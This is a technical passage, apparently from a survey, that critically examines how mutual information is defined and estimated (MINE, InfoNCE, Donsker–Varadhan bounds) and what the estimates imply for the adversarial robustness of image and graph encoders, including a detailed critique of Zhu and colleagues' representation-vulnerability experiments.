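Their experiment on which kind of feature a network uses is more informative. They trained ten networks and rewarded five for following adversarial perturbations. If a perturbation pushed a picture of one person towards another person's class, the network had to learn the second person's label. This favours useful, non-robust features, much like the mislabelled training set of Ilyas and colleagues. Leakage fell from 84% to 6.5%. Reconstructing faces therefore seems to depend on robust features, which fits the finding that adversarially trained encoders are easier to invert.

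### The amount of information and the kind

Robustness depends more on which information an encoder discards than on how much. This can be proved in the example with x₁ and x₂, where two features carry equal information about both the input and the label but have adversarial risks of 10% and 100%. The evidence for trained networks is less direct. Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, varied β in several bottleneck methods and found the best robustness at the knee of the curve that plots relevance against complexity. Compressing beyond that point loses label information quickly. The result is evidence against maximum compression, but it also suggests that some compression helps.

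A direct test would hold I(X;Z) fixed and change only which information the features keep. None of these experiments did that, and such a test would require reliable estimates of mutual information, which are hard to get for real networks. The best CEB model's results suggest that compression may also have a modest benefit of its own, but Korshunova and colleagues could not explain why other CEB models trained the same way from different random seeds did much worse.

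## Why mutual information between inputs and features is hard to define and estimate

Part of the difficulty is that the true mutual information between input and features is often useless, because for most networks it is either infinite or the same for every encoder. An ordinary encoder g is deterministic, so I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the features Z = g(X). If the features vary continuously, that entropy is infinite, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits.

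Zhu and colleagues define mutual information as an integral over the joint density of X and Z. When Z = g(X), no such density exists, because all the pairs (x, g(x)) lie on a surface with zero volume. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) therefore uses a more general definition. It divides the possible values of X and of Z into finitely many cells, calculates the mutual information between the cells, and takes the supremum over all such divisions. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and the encoder returns it unchanged, dividing each variable into n equal cells gives log n, because the cell of X determines the cell of Z. Since n can be as large as we like, I(X;Z) is infinite. The argument extends to any encoder that is continuous somewhere, as long as its output is a continuous variable.

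*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that if the inputs to a trained network have a continuous component, the mutual information between inputs and features is infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weights. The theorem covers sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU activations. Ordinary ReLU units need separate treatment because they output exactly zero for many inputs, but the information is still infinite unless the features take only a discrete set of values. Narrowing a layer does not make the information finite, because a single sigmoid neuron can encode unlimited detail in the later decimal places of its output.

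Stored images are discrete. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has 8 bits, so an image carries at most 24,576 bits. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) assumes a finite set of inputs for this reason. But if the encoder maps different inputs to different features, I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the inputs, whatever else the encoder does. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) makes this point about networks with strictly increasing activations. For m equally likely images with distinct features, I(X;Z) is log m (9.21 nats for 10,000 images), whether the network is robust, fragile or has random weights.

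### The effect on representation vulnerability

Both problems carry over to representation vulnerability (RV), the mutual information lost under the worst input shift. For continuous inputs and features, the mutual information is infinite without an attack, but an attacker can make it finite by rounding the inputs, so RV is infinite. For example, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value, the attacker can round every value down to a multiple of 8/255. This leaves 32 possibilities, or 5 bits, for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the image and its features each carry at most 15,360 bits.

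The same happens at any positive budget, so no encoder with continuous features is (ε, τ)-robust for any finite τ. Zhu and colleagues' general lower bound on adversarial risk contains the expression I(X;Z) − RV, which here becomes infinity minus infinity. The bound still makes sense if we write it with the worst-case information instead, since that is finite and is all the proof requires.

On a finite sample, RV is finite, but the attacker can lower the information only by making two inputs or their feature vectors exactly equal. If the attacker merges 10,000 images into 5,000 pairs, the information falls from 9.21 to 8.52 nats. For a ten-class task, even the sharper form of the lower bound rules nothing out until the information drops below 2.30 nats, which means that the 10,000 images share fewer than ten equally common feature vectors. A gradient search usually stops slightly short of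 an exact match, so the exact information would typically be unchanged after such a search.

### The Donsker–Varadhan bound and MINE

In practice, researchers estimate mutual information by training a network to distinguish genuine pairs from shuffled ones. In a genuine pair, z is the feature vector of x. In a shuffled pair, z comes from another randomly chosen input. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the genuine pairs' distribution p from the shuffled pairs' distribution q, so it is high when the two kinds of pair are easy to tell apart. Let T be a critic, a function that gives each pair a score. Donsker and Varadhan's bound holds for every bounded critic:

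I(X;Z) ≥ E_p[T] − log E_q[e^T].

To prove it, multiply q by e^T and rescale the result so that it is again a probability distribution, r = q·e^T / E_q[e^T]. The right-hand side of the bound is then E_p[log(r/q)]. Since

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log(r/q)] + KL(p‖r)

and the last term cannot be negative, the bound follows. It is exact when T = log(p/q), if that ratio exists.

Take 10,000 equally likely images with distinct features, and a critic that gives genuine pairs a score of F and all other pairs 0. Random shuffling reproduces a genuine pair once in 10,000 times, so the bound is

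F − log( e^F/10,000 + 0.9999 ).

The bound is 4.99 nats for F = 5, 8.84 for F = 10 and 9.21 for F = 15. A critic that gives low scores therefore underestimates the information, and raising its score brings the bound closer to log 10,000.

The mutual information neural estimator (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a neural network as the critic. At each step it draws a batch of genuine input-feature pairs, shuffles the features to get mismatched pairs, and calculates the bound with batch averages in place of expected values. It then adjusts the critic's weights to raise the bound and repeats with a new batch. The final value of the bound is the estimate.

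Replacing the expected values with batch averages weakens the guarantee. The logarithm of a batch average is, on average, below the logarithm of the true mean, so subtracting it makes the estimate too high. The error is larger when the batch misses rare pairs with high scores. If a critic scores genuine pairs at 20 and no shuffled pair in the batch scores high, the estimate is 20 nats, even if the true information is 9.21.

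### InfoNCE and the batch size

InfoNCE, another common estimator, uses a multiple-choice test. For each input in a batch of n pairs, a positive-valued critic f has to pick out the matching features from all n candidates. The estimate is

E[ (1/n) Σᵢ log( f(xᵢ, zᵢ) / ( (1/n) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, zⱼ) ) ) ].

The inner sum includes the matching pair, so the fraction cannot exceed n and the estimate cannot exceed log n. With a batch of 128, the limit is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. A batch would need all 10,000 images to reach 9.21 nats, and comparing every input with every feature vector would take 100 million evaluations of the critic per batch. InfoNCE has this limit, but its variance is much lower than MINE's.

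### What a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that every method has a similar limit if it has to work for all distributions. Suppose a method takes N pairs and returns a number that, whatever the distribution, is no higher than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Then for N ≥ 50, with a probability of at least 96%, the number is at most

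2 ln N + 5.

The proof uses the fact that repeated values are unlikely when N samples come from a distribution with many more than N² values. Without repeats, we can't tell from the sample whether the distribution has a few hundred times N² values or infinitely many. A bound that must hold in both cases can't exceed the entropy of the smaller distribution, which is about 2 ln N plus a constant.

The cap is lower, at ln N, for a method that knows the distribution p of genuine pairs but has to learn about the shuffled pairs from N samples. We can replace the shuffled distribution q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The divergence of p from this mixture is at most ln N, because the mixture gives every event at least 1/N of its probability under p. But N samples from the mixture all come from q with probability at least 1/4, so the method cannot reliably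 distinguish the mixture from q and has to keep its bound below ln N in both cases. McAllester and Stratos give an informal version of this argument for the Donsker–Varadhan bound.

Under the ln N cap, certifying 20 nats takes at least e²⁰ (about 485 million) samples. The general theorem gives a weaker lower bound of about 1,800 samples for 20 nats, but its bound for 100 nats is still more than 4 × 10²⁰.

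Belghazi and colleagues claimed that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos found that the proof misused Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the quantity being averaged. The proof used the range of the critic's score T instead of the range of e^T. With the correct range, the required number of samples grows exponentially with the largest possible score.

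The lower bound on adversarial risk remains valid if we overestimate the information that survives an attack, but not if we underestimate it, so it needs an upper bound on that information. For continuous variables, no finite upper bound computed from a sample can hold for all distributions, because an event too rare to appear in the sample could contribute infinite information. MINE and InfoNCE estimate mutual information using lower bounds, so putting their estimates into the theorem can give a "minimum" risk above the true one. An RV estimate is the difference between two such estimates, so it is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound on the true RV.

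### Variance and failed consistency checks

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that MINE can be unstable even with a perfect critic. For that critic, e^T is the ratio r = p/q, whose average over all shuffled pairs is exactly 1. MINE replaces this average with one over n sampled pairs, and the variance of the sample average is at least

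(e^I − 1)/n,

where I is the true mutual information. The variance of r under q is E_q[r²] − 1, which equals E_p[r] − 1. By Jensen's inequality, E_p[r] is at least e raised to the power E_p[log r], and E_p[log r] is I. With I = 9.21 nats and n = 128, the average that should be 1 has a standard deviation of at least 8.8. Most batches give far too low an average, and a few give an enormous one.

Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits each value of e^T to a fixed range when it calculates this average. This reduces the variance, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) tested SMILE on synthetic data whose true mutual information was 8 bits, and it greatly overestimated this value as the sample grew.

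Researchers can still check an estimator for consistency when they don't know the true mutual information. Song and Ermon estimated the information between an image and its top rows, then repeated this for two independent images together. The second estimate should be twice the first. For MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE, it was close to double only when very few rows were visible, and with many rows the two estimates were about the same. An estimator based on generative models passed this test almost perfectly but failed others, including one with independent variables, where the estimate should have been zero.

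Estimation errors can be very large when mutual information is high. McAllester and Stratos tested estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables with 106.3 nats of mutual information, using batches of 128. MINE estimated 34.6 nats and InfoNCE 4.85, even though each method's settings were tuned to bring its estimate as close as possible to the known value. Their own method, which estimates two entropies separately and subtracts them, gave 104.2. Its estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound. The method also had the advantage of a model that matched the Gaussian data, though a mismatched model did equally well.

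### Estimated information and useful features

Some methods train encoders without labels by maximizing estimates of this kind, and the encoders often work well. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested whether mutual information explains this success. They split MNIST digits into top and bottom halves, encoded each half with a separate network, and trained the networks to maximize the estimated information between the two sets of features. They then trained a linear probe to identify the digit from the features of the top half.

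The encoders in Tschannen and colleagues' main experiment were invertible by design, so training could not change the true mutual information. Yet the estimate rose during training, and so did the probe's accuracy. They also trained an invertible encoder to make linear classification as hard as possible. Its features preserved just as much information, but a linear probe did worse on them than on raw pixels. Lossless file compression would probably have a similar effect, since a compressed file keeps every detail of a picture in a form that a linear classifier can hardly use.

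In another experiment, the network started out invertible but was not constrained to stay that way, and maximizing the estimate made it progressively harder to invert. Simple critics also led to better features than more powerful ones, even though the powerful critics gave tighter bounds. Tschannen and colleagues conclude that the success of these methods depends heavily on the architecture of the encoder and the critic, and only loosely on mutual information.

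The same invariance is a problem for robustness. Amjad and Geiger point out that a reversible transformation can make the features much more sensitive to small changes in the input without changing the mutual information. They suggest that penalizing the unwanted properties directly may be better than repairing the information measure.

### Noise, bins and slices

Adding noise makes the mutual information finite. Goldfeld and colleagues studied networks with Gaussian noise added to each neuron's output. The mutual information is then I(X; g(X) + σN), where N is standard Gaussian noise, and it changes smoothly as features approach each other. For two equally likely images with distinct features, the mutual information is 0.69 nats without noise. With noise, it is about 0.001 nats if the features are a tenth of σ apart, which better describes what a classifier could use.

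As with the Fisher information penalty, adding noise requires choosing σ, and rescaling the features then changes the result. If the deployed network has no noise, its classifier also receives more information than was measured, so a lower bound on adversarial risk based on the noisy features does not apply to it.

Quantisation, or sorting the feature values into bins, has similar drawbacks. The information becomes the entropy of the bins, which is finite but depends on their width. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes that binning also suffers from the curse of dimensionality. With 64 features and only two bins for each, there are 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) combinations. Unless the features are strongly correlated, nearly every one of 10,000 images will have a combination to itself, which brings the estimate back to about 9.21 nats. Binning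 also counts a tiny movement across the edge of a bin as a complete change.

Sliced mutual information avoids estimation in high dimensions by projecting each of the two variables onto a random direction, estimating the mutual information between the two resulting numbers, and averaging over many directions. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured it between a ResNet-18's features for clean training images and its features for the same images altered slightly to stop networks from learning from them. With a histogram estimator, the value was 0.67 for random noise, which barely affected test accuracy, and 0.50 for the paper's own method, which reduced accuracy from 94% to 10%. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends. Sliced mutual information may therefore be useful for comparing networks or attacks even when its absolute value means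 little.

However, sliced mutual information violates the data-processing inequality. Suppose one of 64 features indicates the label and the other 63 are noise. A random projection picks up mostly noise, so the sliced information about the label is low. Deleting the 63 noise features raises it, even though processing cannot increase ordinary mutual information. The proof of the lower bound on adversarial risk relies on the data-processing inequality, so it doesn't apply to sliced mutual information.

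### Learned summaries and recent benchmarks

Another approach is to compress both variables to a few numbers before comparing them. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that neural estimators can be reliable when the dependence between two variables has only a few hidden dimensions. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables from 10 hidden dimensions, with 4 bits of mutual information. InfoNCE's estimate came close to the true value with 256 samples. With 100 hidden dimensions, it recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 hidden dimensions its estimate stayed far below the true value.

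Their procedure also includes a check for failure. They stop training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, then repeat the estimate on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data. If the results follow a straight line, they extrapolate it to an infinite sample. Otherwise they report that no reliable estimate is possible. For pairs of noisy MNIST images that share only the digit's class, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of about 3.3 bits.

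The largest recent comparison is *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, by Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026). They built pairs of real images with a known amount of shared information, for example by drawing both from the same class or by linking their brightness. The table shows the error of four estimators in nats. KSG is a classical method based on distances to nearest neighbours, and MINDE-C uses generative diffusion models. The CIFAR-10 columns use features from a trained ResNet instead of pixels.

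| Estimator | MNIST, shared class (true value 2.3) | MNIST, linked brightness (true value 5) | CIFAR-10, 16 features (true value 2.3) | CIFAR-10, 512 features (true value 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | too slow | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.12 | unstable |

Compression made estimation much easier. Critic-based neural methods failed completely on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images but were nearly perfect on the ResNet features. Foresti and colleagues found no estimator that was best everywhere. Nearest-neighbour methods did best in low dimensions, while MINDE worked better with large amounts of information but needed more data.

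MINDE-C still made large errors when the true mutual information was high. For 64-dimensional Gaussian variables that shared 128 nats, it estimated about 100. When a reversible transformation made each coordinate uniform instead of Gaussian, the estimate fell to about 50, although the true value was unchanged. An estimator with this weakness could rank one encoder above another just because their features have differently shaped distributions.

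Limited numerical precision alone can spoil an estimate. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have mutual information of −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats, which is 6.56 for ρ = 0.999999. An error of one millionth in ρ, roughly the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, could raise ρ to 1 and make the estimate infinite. Foresti and colleagues observed that estimates levelled off near 6.56 nats in their low-dimensional tests.

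Some new estimators have been tested only on easy problems. *NMINE* (2026), which combines MINE with neural entropy estimates to give a normalized score, was more accurate than a KSG-based method on Gaussian data with one to eight dimensions.

Good results on these benchmarks are weak evidence that an estimator is accurate for a deterministic encoder g. The pairs in the image tests share a few nats of information, such as a class label, and are otherwise independent. With a deterministic encoder, there is no independent noise between X and g(X), so their true mutual information is infinite or log m.

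### Usable information

Usable information considers only a chosen family of classifiers, such as linear probes, instead of all possible classifiers. It measures how much the features reduce the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier in the family can achieve. With ten equally common classes, the cross-entropy without features is 2.30 nats. If the best linear probe achieves 0.70, the features contain 1.60 nats of linearly usable information about the label.

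This quantity is finite for continuous features, and researchers can estimate it by ordinary training, although the estimate will be too low if the probe is imperfectly trained. It requires a label or another target, and it can increase with processing. For example, an encrypted photograph contains all the information in the original, but a linear probe can use almost none of it until the file is decrypted. A low value under attack therefore limits only the chosen family of classifiers, and a classifier h outside that family might still be robust.

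Estimates from MINE and InfoNCE also depend on what a particular family of functions, the critics, can detect. Zhu and colleagues estimated at most 1.75 nats of mutual information between the unattacked input and the ten class scores of CIFAR-10 networks. The exact value for 10,000 images with distinct scores is 9.21 nats, so even the highest estimate was less than a fifth of it.

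## Measuring representation vulnerability on real networks

To estimate representation vulnerability (RV), Zhu and colleagues need both the clean and the worst-case mutual information. They estimate the clean value with MINE. The worst-case value is harder to estimate because they must search for the worst shift while relying on an unreliable estimate of mutual information.

### Alternating between attacker and critic

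Nobody has the full distribution of photographs, so Zhu and colleagues replace it with m sample images. The attacker may move each image to one point within ε of the original. For perturbed images x′ and a critic T, the Donsker–Varadhan bound on the sample is

J(x′, T) = average of T(x′ᵢ, g(x′ᵢ)) − log( average of e^{T(x′ᵢ, g(x′ⱼ))} ).

The first average runs over genuine pairs and the second over randomly mismatched ones. On paper, the estimate is the value of J when the attacker chooses x′ to make it as small as possible and the critic then makes it as large as possible. The procedure for CIFAR-10 is as follows:

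1. Draw a batch of 128 images and pick mismatched partners for each at random.
2. Hold the critic fixed and run PGD on the whole batch to lower J, with seven steps of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed and adjust the critic's weights by one gradient step to raise J.
4. Repeat with new batches, each time starting from clean images, and keep the critic that reached the highest J after an attack.
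5. Split the test images into batches, attack each batch against this critic, and average the resulting values of J.

The perturbations interact through the mismatched pairs, so the attacker chooses them jointly, as the definition requires, but only within each batch. The search is also slow. It took about 60% of training time when Zhang and colleagues adapted the code to train their own encoder.

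The critic consists of two networks, one for the image and one for the features. Each outputs a long vector, and the score is the inner product of the two vectors. Zhu and colleagues adapted a design in which the critic shares layers with the encoder, but they keep the two completely separate. Their critic must therefore learn from scratch which features g would produce for a given image.

### Errors in both directions

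If PGD stops short of the worst shift, as it may after only seven steps, the worst-case estimate is too high.

The critic causes the opposite error when it misses information that is there. In *MINE* (2018), Belghazi and colleagues warn that the gradient from a single batch is biased and correct it with a moving average. The algorithm in Zhu and colleagues' paper uses the uncorrected gradient, which may make their critic worse.

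The order of the steps also lowers the estimate. In the definition, the attacker commits to a shift first, and the mutual information then includes everything that any critic could detect. In the algorithm, the critic comes first and the attacker responds to it. Moving second is never a disadvantage:

max over T of min over x′ of J ≤ min over x′ of max over T of J.

The algorithm searches for the left-hand side, but the definition uses the right-hand side. Neither search is guaranteed to converge, so the result may not equal either side.

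For example, suppose a network outputs one of ten equally common classes, and an attacker can make it output either the correct class or the next one in a fixed cycle. The attacker minimizes the information by merging the classes into five pairs, which leaves log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. Suppose also that a critic recognises the true class in the image, even after the attack, and gives a score of 5 if the network's output matches it and 0 otherwise. On clean images, J is 2.24 nats. If the attacker moves every output to the next class, the output never matches the true class and J falls to −2.76, even though the output still takes ten equally likely values and the information is still 2.30 nats. A critic trained on such attacks could learn to give both classes a high score and recover almost all of the 1.61 nats. With a real network, the critic has far more kinds of perturbation to learn, and it can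 no longer adapt in the final test.

Sampling adds further errors. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds because it uses batch averages. The table shows how each error affects the two terms and their difference.

| Source of error | Clean information | Worst-case information | RV |
|---|---|---|---|
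| PGD misses the worst shift | no effect | too high | too low |
| The attack fools a critic that cannot adapt | no effect | too low | too high |
| The critic misses some information | too low | too low | either |
| Batch average inside the logarithm | too high | too high | either |
| m images instead of the full distribution | too low | too low | either |

The estimated RV can therefore be too high or too low. Zhu and colleagues report consistent results for batch sizes from 128 to 512, but this is a weak check. According to Song and Ermon's analysis, the batch size must grow in proportion to e^I to keep MINE's variance steady, so quadrupling it allows only 1.39 more nats of mutual information at the same variance.

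### RV and the adversarial gap on CIFAR-10

Zhu and colleagues had proved a link between RV and the adversarial gap only for one-bit features of Gaussian data. To test whether the link holds more widely, they compared VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Some were trained conventionally, and others were trained adversarially with a budget of 2/255 or 8/255. The representation was the logit layer, which outputs the ten class scores.

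Networks with a lower estimated RV had smaller adversarial gaps. Zhu and colleagues describe the relationship as approximately consistent and suggest that it may hold in general. Their evidence is a scatter plot, and they give no correlation coefficient.

Two features of the design could make the correlation look stronger than it is. The networks fall into three groups by training method, and any quantity that adversarial training changes would correlate with the gap across these groups. A stricter test would be whether RV predicts the gap among networks trained in the same way. Zhu and colleagues also used PGD to measure both RV and the gap. If a network's gradients are uninformative, PGD will underestimate its gap and probably its RV too, which would tend to inflate the correlation.

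### The ceilings on robust accuracy

The same estimates can go into the general lower bound on adversarial risk. Turned round, the bound gives a ceiling on accuracy under attack:

ceiling = (I_min + log 2) / log 10,

where I_min is the worst-case mutual information in nats.

| Networks | Estimated I_min | Ceiling | Observed robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally trained | close to 0 | about 30% | close to 0% |
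| Adversarially trained | up to 1.08 nats | about 75% | about 50% |

The highest worst-case estimate, 1.08 nats, came from an adversarially trained DenseNet121 and gives a ceiling of 77.0%. Zhu and colleagues call the bound reasonably tight.

The 30% ceiling for the conventional networks follows entirely from their estimate of zero. It is log 2 / log 10 = 0.301, the lowest value the formula can give for ten classes. Any representation with an estimate of zero would get the same ceiling, even a constant representation. The sharper form of Fano's inequality lowers the ceiling to 10% for these networks and to 71.5% for the DenseNet121.

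Even 10% is well above the observed accuracy, but the two figures describe different classifiers. The ceiling applies to the best possible downstream classifier, while Zhu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the network's own rule, which picks the largest logit. A classifier that ignores the logits and always outputs "cat" keeps 10% accuracy under any attack. An observed accuracy of 0% therefore doesn't mean that the best classifier on these logits also scores 0%, so the comparison doesn't show how tight the bound is.

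### Why the ceilings are not certificates

Because MINE can underestimate I_min, these ceilings may be too low. If the true worst-case information of the DenseNet121's logits were 1.61 nats instead of 1.08, the ceiling would be 100% and the theorem would impose no limit.

Zhu and colleagues' own figures for clean images show that this problem occurs in practice. The theorem also holds for ε = 0, where it limits ordinary accuracy. Their estimates of clean information for the logits of conventionally trained networks were at most 1.25 nats, which would limit accuracy to 84.4%. Yet even their small convolutional network classified 86.33% of clean test images correctly. By the sharper form of Fano's inequality, that accuracy requires at least 1.60 nats, so the estimate for this network is at least 0.35 nats too low.

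The attacked results contain no such contradiction, but their ceilings are no better supported. A robust accuracy of 50% requires only 0.51 nats, so an estimate of 1.08 could be far too low without conflicting with any observation. Zhu's summary presents the ResNet18 result as a limit for any downstream classifier (the logit layer "only admits an adversarial accuracy of ~75%"), but the experiment does not establish that limit.

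Poole and colleagues show how to turn a trained critic into a genuine lower bound on mutual information. They replace the logarithm with a straight line that lies above it,

log x ≤ x/a + log a − 1 for any a > 0,

so that averaging over a batch no longer introduces a bias. That would remove one error from the table, but a ceiling on accuracy needs an upper bound on information.

An upper bound on I_min is available if the encoder adds noise with a known distribution. Poole and colleagues note that the average divergence that the variational information bottleneck penalizes is then never below the mutual information. A developer could shift the inputs with any attack and calculate this average on the shifted inputs. Because I_min is the smallest mutual information over all shifts, a weak attack still gives a valid bound, though a looser one. If the average were 0.8 nats, for instance, the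 sharper form would limit every classifier on these features to 62% accuracy under attack, apart from sampling error in the average. The noiseless networks that Zhu and colleagues tested map each image to a single point in feature space, so the bound is infinite with a continuous reference distribution.

### How much of the correlation restates accuracy

Logits exist to represent the class, so their estimated information may largely reflect how often the network is right. Consider a critic that recognises the class in an image, even under attack, and checks only whether the largest logit agrees. It gives a score of F for agreement and 0 otherwise. If a network has accuracy a and the ten classes are equally common, genuine pairs agree with probability a and mismatched pairs with probability 1/10, so

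J = aF − log(0.1·e^F + 0.9).

With the best choice of F, this becomes

J = log 10 − H₂(a) − (1 − a) log 9,

where H₂ is in nats. The estimate depends on nothing except accuracy. If a is the robust accuracy, the same formula gives the worst-case term, so the estimated RV depends only on the two accuracies that also determine the gap.

The table applies this formula to the small CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracies Zhu and colleagues report.

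| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap | RV from the class-only critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 86.33% | 0.07% | 86 points | 1.50 nats |
| Adversarial | 70.71% | 40.50% | 30 points | 0.73 nats |

RV falls as the gap falls here, even though the critic detects only whether the prediction is correct. A correlation at the logit layer is therefore roughly what we would expect even if information and robustness had no deeper connection.

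The real critic detected something other than class. Its estimates of clean information reached 1.75 nats for adversarially trained networks but only 1.25 for conventional ones, whereas the class-only critic gives 1.05 nats for the adversarially trained network and 1.60 for the conventional one. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the information in robust representations generalizes better to new images. Robust logits may also be easier for a separate network to predict from the image, in which case the estimate would partly measure predictability.

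Repeating the experiment at an earlier layer would better separate RV from accuracy. For each encoder, one could estimate RV at that layer, adversarially train several new classifiers on the layer's features, and compare RV with the best robust accuracy they achieve.

### Single neurons

Zhu and colleagues did examine an earlier layer, the second convolutional layer of the small network, but one neuron at a time. The layer has 128 kernels. Each kernel's output depends on a 10 × 10 pixel patch, and they treated the function from patch to output as a feature. They estimated the mutual information and vulnerability of each feature in conventional and adversarially trained networks, averaging over two networks of each kind.

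The distributions differed clearly, with lower vulnerability in the adversarially trained networks. Robustness to attack therefore affects features well before the logits, in layers where the information is less directly tied to the class. Saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences a feature, were also less noisy for the robust networks. However, Zhu and colleagues display these maps for only four arbitrarily chosen kernels.

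They acknowledge that vulnerability at this layer does not rule out a robust downstream classifier. They add that the difference becomes more distinct in higher layers, where it could be the bottleneck, but they plot only the second layer.

Even if individual neurons are vulnerable, that would not prove that the whole layer is vulnerable either. The sum over neurons limits the layer's information only if every term uses the same input shift, and an attacker may need one perturbation to make the first neuron uninformative and a different one for the second.

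### Later work by other groups

No other group appears to have repeated the logit-layer or neuron experiments, although Zhu and colleagues released their code. Two groups have used the definition for training, but neither compares measured RV with the adversarial gap. Zhang and colleagues use the MINE-based estimator, give its critic the private attribute as an extra input, and report accuracy and privacy leakage. Xu and colleagues replace MINE with a critic that is given a summary of the whole graph and distinguishes the features of nodes in the real graph from those in a corrupted one. They report performance on downstream tasks.

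One of Xu and colleagues' comparisons bears indirectly on the link between information and accuracy. Their attack changes a graph's connections to lower the information estimate, without using labels. On the Polblogs network, it reduced node classification accuracy more than each of four other attacks for ten of the eleven models tested under all five. For the eleventh, which uses spectral clustering, it did the least damage. DGI, an encoder trained by maximizing mutual information, scored 75.2% under this attack and between 84.8% and 86.6% under the others. Lowering the estimate seems to damage features that classifiers need. However, three of the other four attacks choose connections only by how central their endpoints are, so they may be weak baselines.

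## Training encoders to satisfy these definitions

A measure of robustness can also serve as a training objective. The methods in this section all attack inputs during training, unlike bottleneck training, which penalizes information. At each step, PGD searches for perturbations that make the objective worse, and training then updates the encoder's weights to improve it. This is adversarial training with a different loss in place of the classification error, so any gain in downstream robustness may come mostly from the attacks rather than from the definition behind the loss.

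### Maximizing worst-case information

Zhu and colleagues start from the principle that an encoder should keep as much information about its input as possible, and subtract a penalty for representation vulnerability (RV). They maximize

I(X; g(X)) − β · RV_ε(g),

where β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Since RV is the clean information I minus the worst-case information I_min, the objective equals

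I − β(I − I_min) = (1 − β) · I + β · I_min.

At β = 1 the clean information cancels, which leaves a contest between encoder and attacker:

max over g of min over X′ of I(X′; g(X′)).

The choice of β can change which encoder ranks higher. In the earlier example with inputs 0, 1, 10 and 11, the encoder that returned its input had 2 bits of clean information and 1 bit in the worst case, while the encoder that output whether the input exceeded 5 had 1 bit in both. They tie at β = 1. The first ranks higher for any smaller β and the second for any larger one, because a β above 1 penalizes clean information.

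Zhu and colleagues use β = 1, which matches their lower bound on adversarial risk because that bound depends only on I_min. They train the encoder without labels, using the same algorithm they use to estimate I_min, except that after each attack they update the encoder's weights as well as the critic's to raise the Donsker–Varadhan estimate. They then freeze the encoder and train a two-layer network or a linear probe on labelled images.

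The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. The standard encoder was trained with the same method, but without attacks. "Stopped early" means they kept the version of the classifier with the best accuracy under attack.

| Encoder | Training of the classifier | Two-layer, clean | Two-layer, attacked | Linear, clean | Linear, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.2% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
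| Standard | Adversarial | 29.8% | 15.1% | 22.8% | 10.3% |
| Worst-case | Ordinary | 62.5% | 14.1% | 50.3% | 11.0% |
| Worst-case | Ordinary, stopped early | 51.6% | 27.5% | 48.6% | 13.5% |
| Worst-case | Adversarial | 52.3% | 31.5% | 43.6% | 25.2% |
| Supervised, whole network | Ordinary | 86.3% | 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised, whole network | Adversarial | 70.7% | 40.5% | 72.4% | 40.0% |

The worst-case encoder is clearly better than the standard one, but the classifier matters almost as much. With ordinary training, the two-layer network reached 14.1% accuracy under attack, only slightly above the 10% it would get by always giving the same answer. Adversarial training of the classifier more than doubled this accuracy, and early stopping nearly doubled it, even though the early-stopped classifier never trained on attacked images. The encoder therefore seems to produce both robust and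 fragile features, and a classifier that trains longer on clean images seems to rely more on the fragile ones.

The other three datasets show the same ranking. The figures below are accuracies of a two-layer classifier under attack, except those in the last column.

| Dataset | ε | Standard encoder, adversarial classifier | Worst-case encoder, ordinary classifier | Worst-case encoder, adversarial classifier | Supervised adversarial training |
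|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 60.6% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 15.0% | 5.4% | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4/255 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

On SVHN, the adversarially trained classifier on the standard encoder had an accuracy of 19.59% both with and without an attack. Because 19.59% of the test images show the digit 1, the classifier had evidently learned to answer "1" every time. The failures on CIFAR-10 show only that this training procedure did not find a robust classifier on the vulnerable encoder, though Zhu and colleagues take them as a sign that none can be found. The attacks were also weak, with seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and ten on the other datasets, so the robust accuracies are probably too high.

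### Information or adversarial training?

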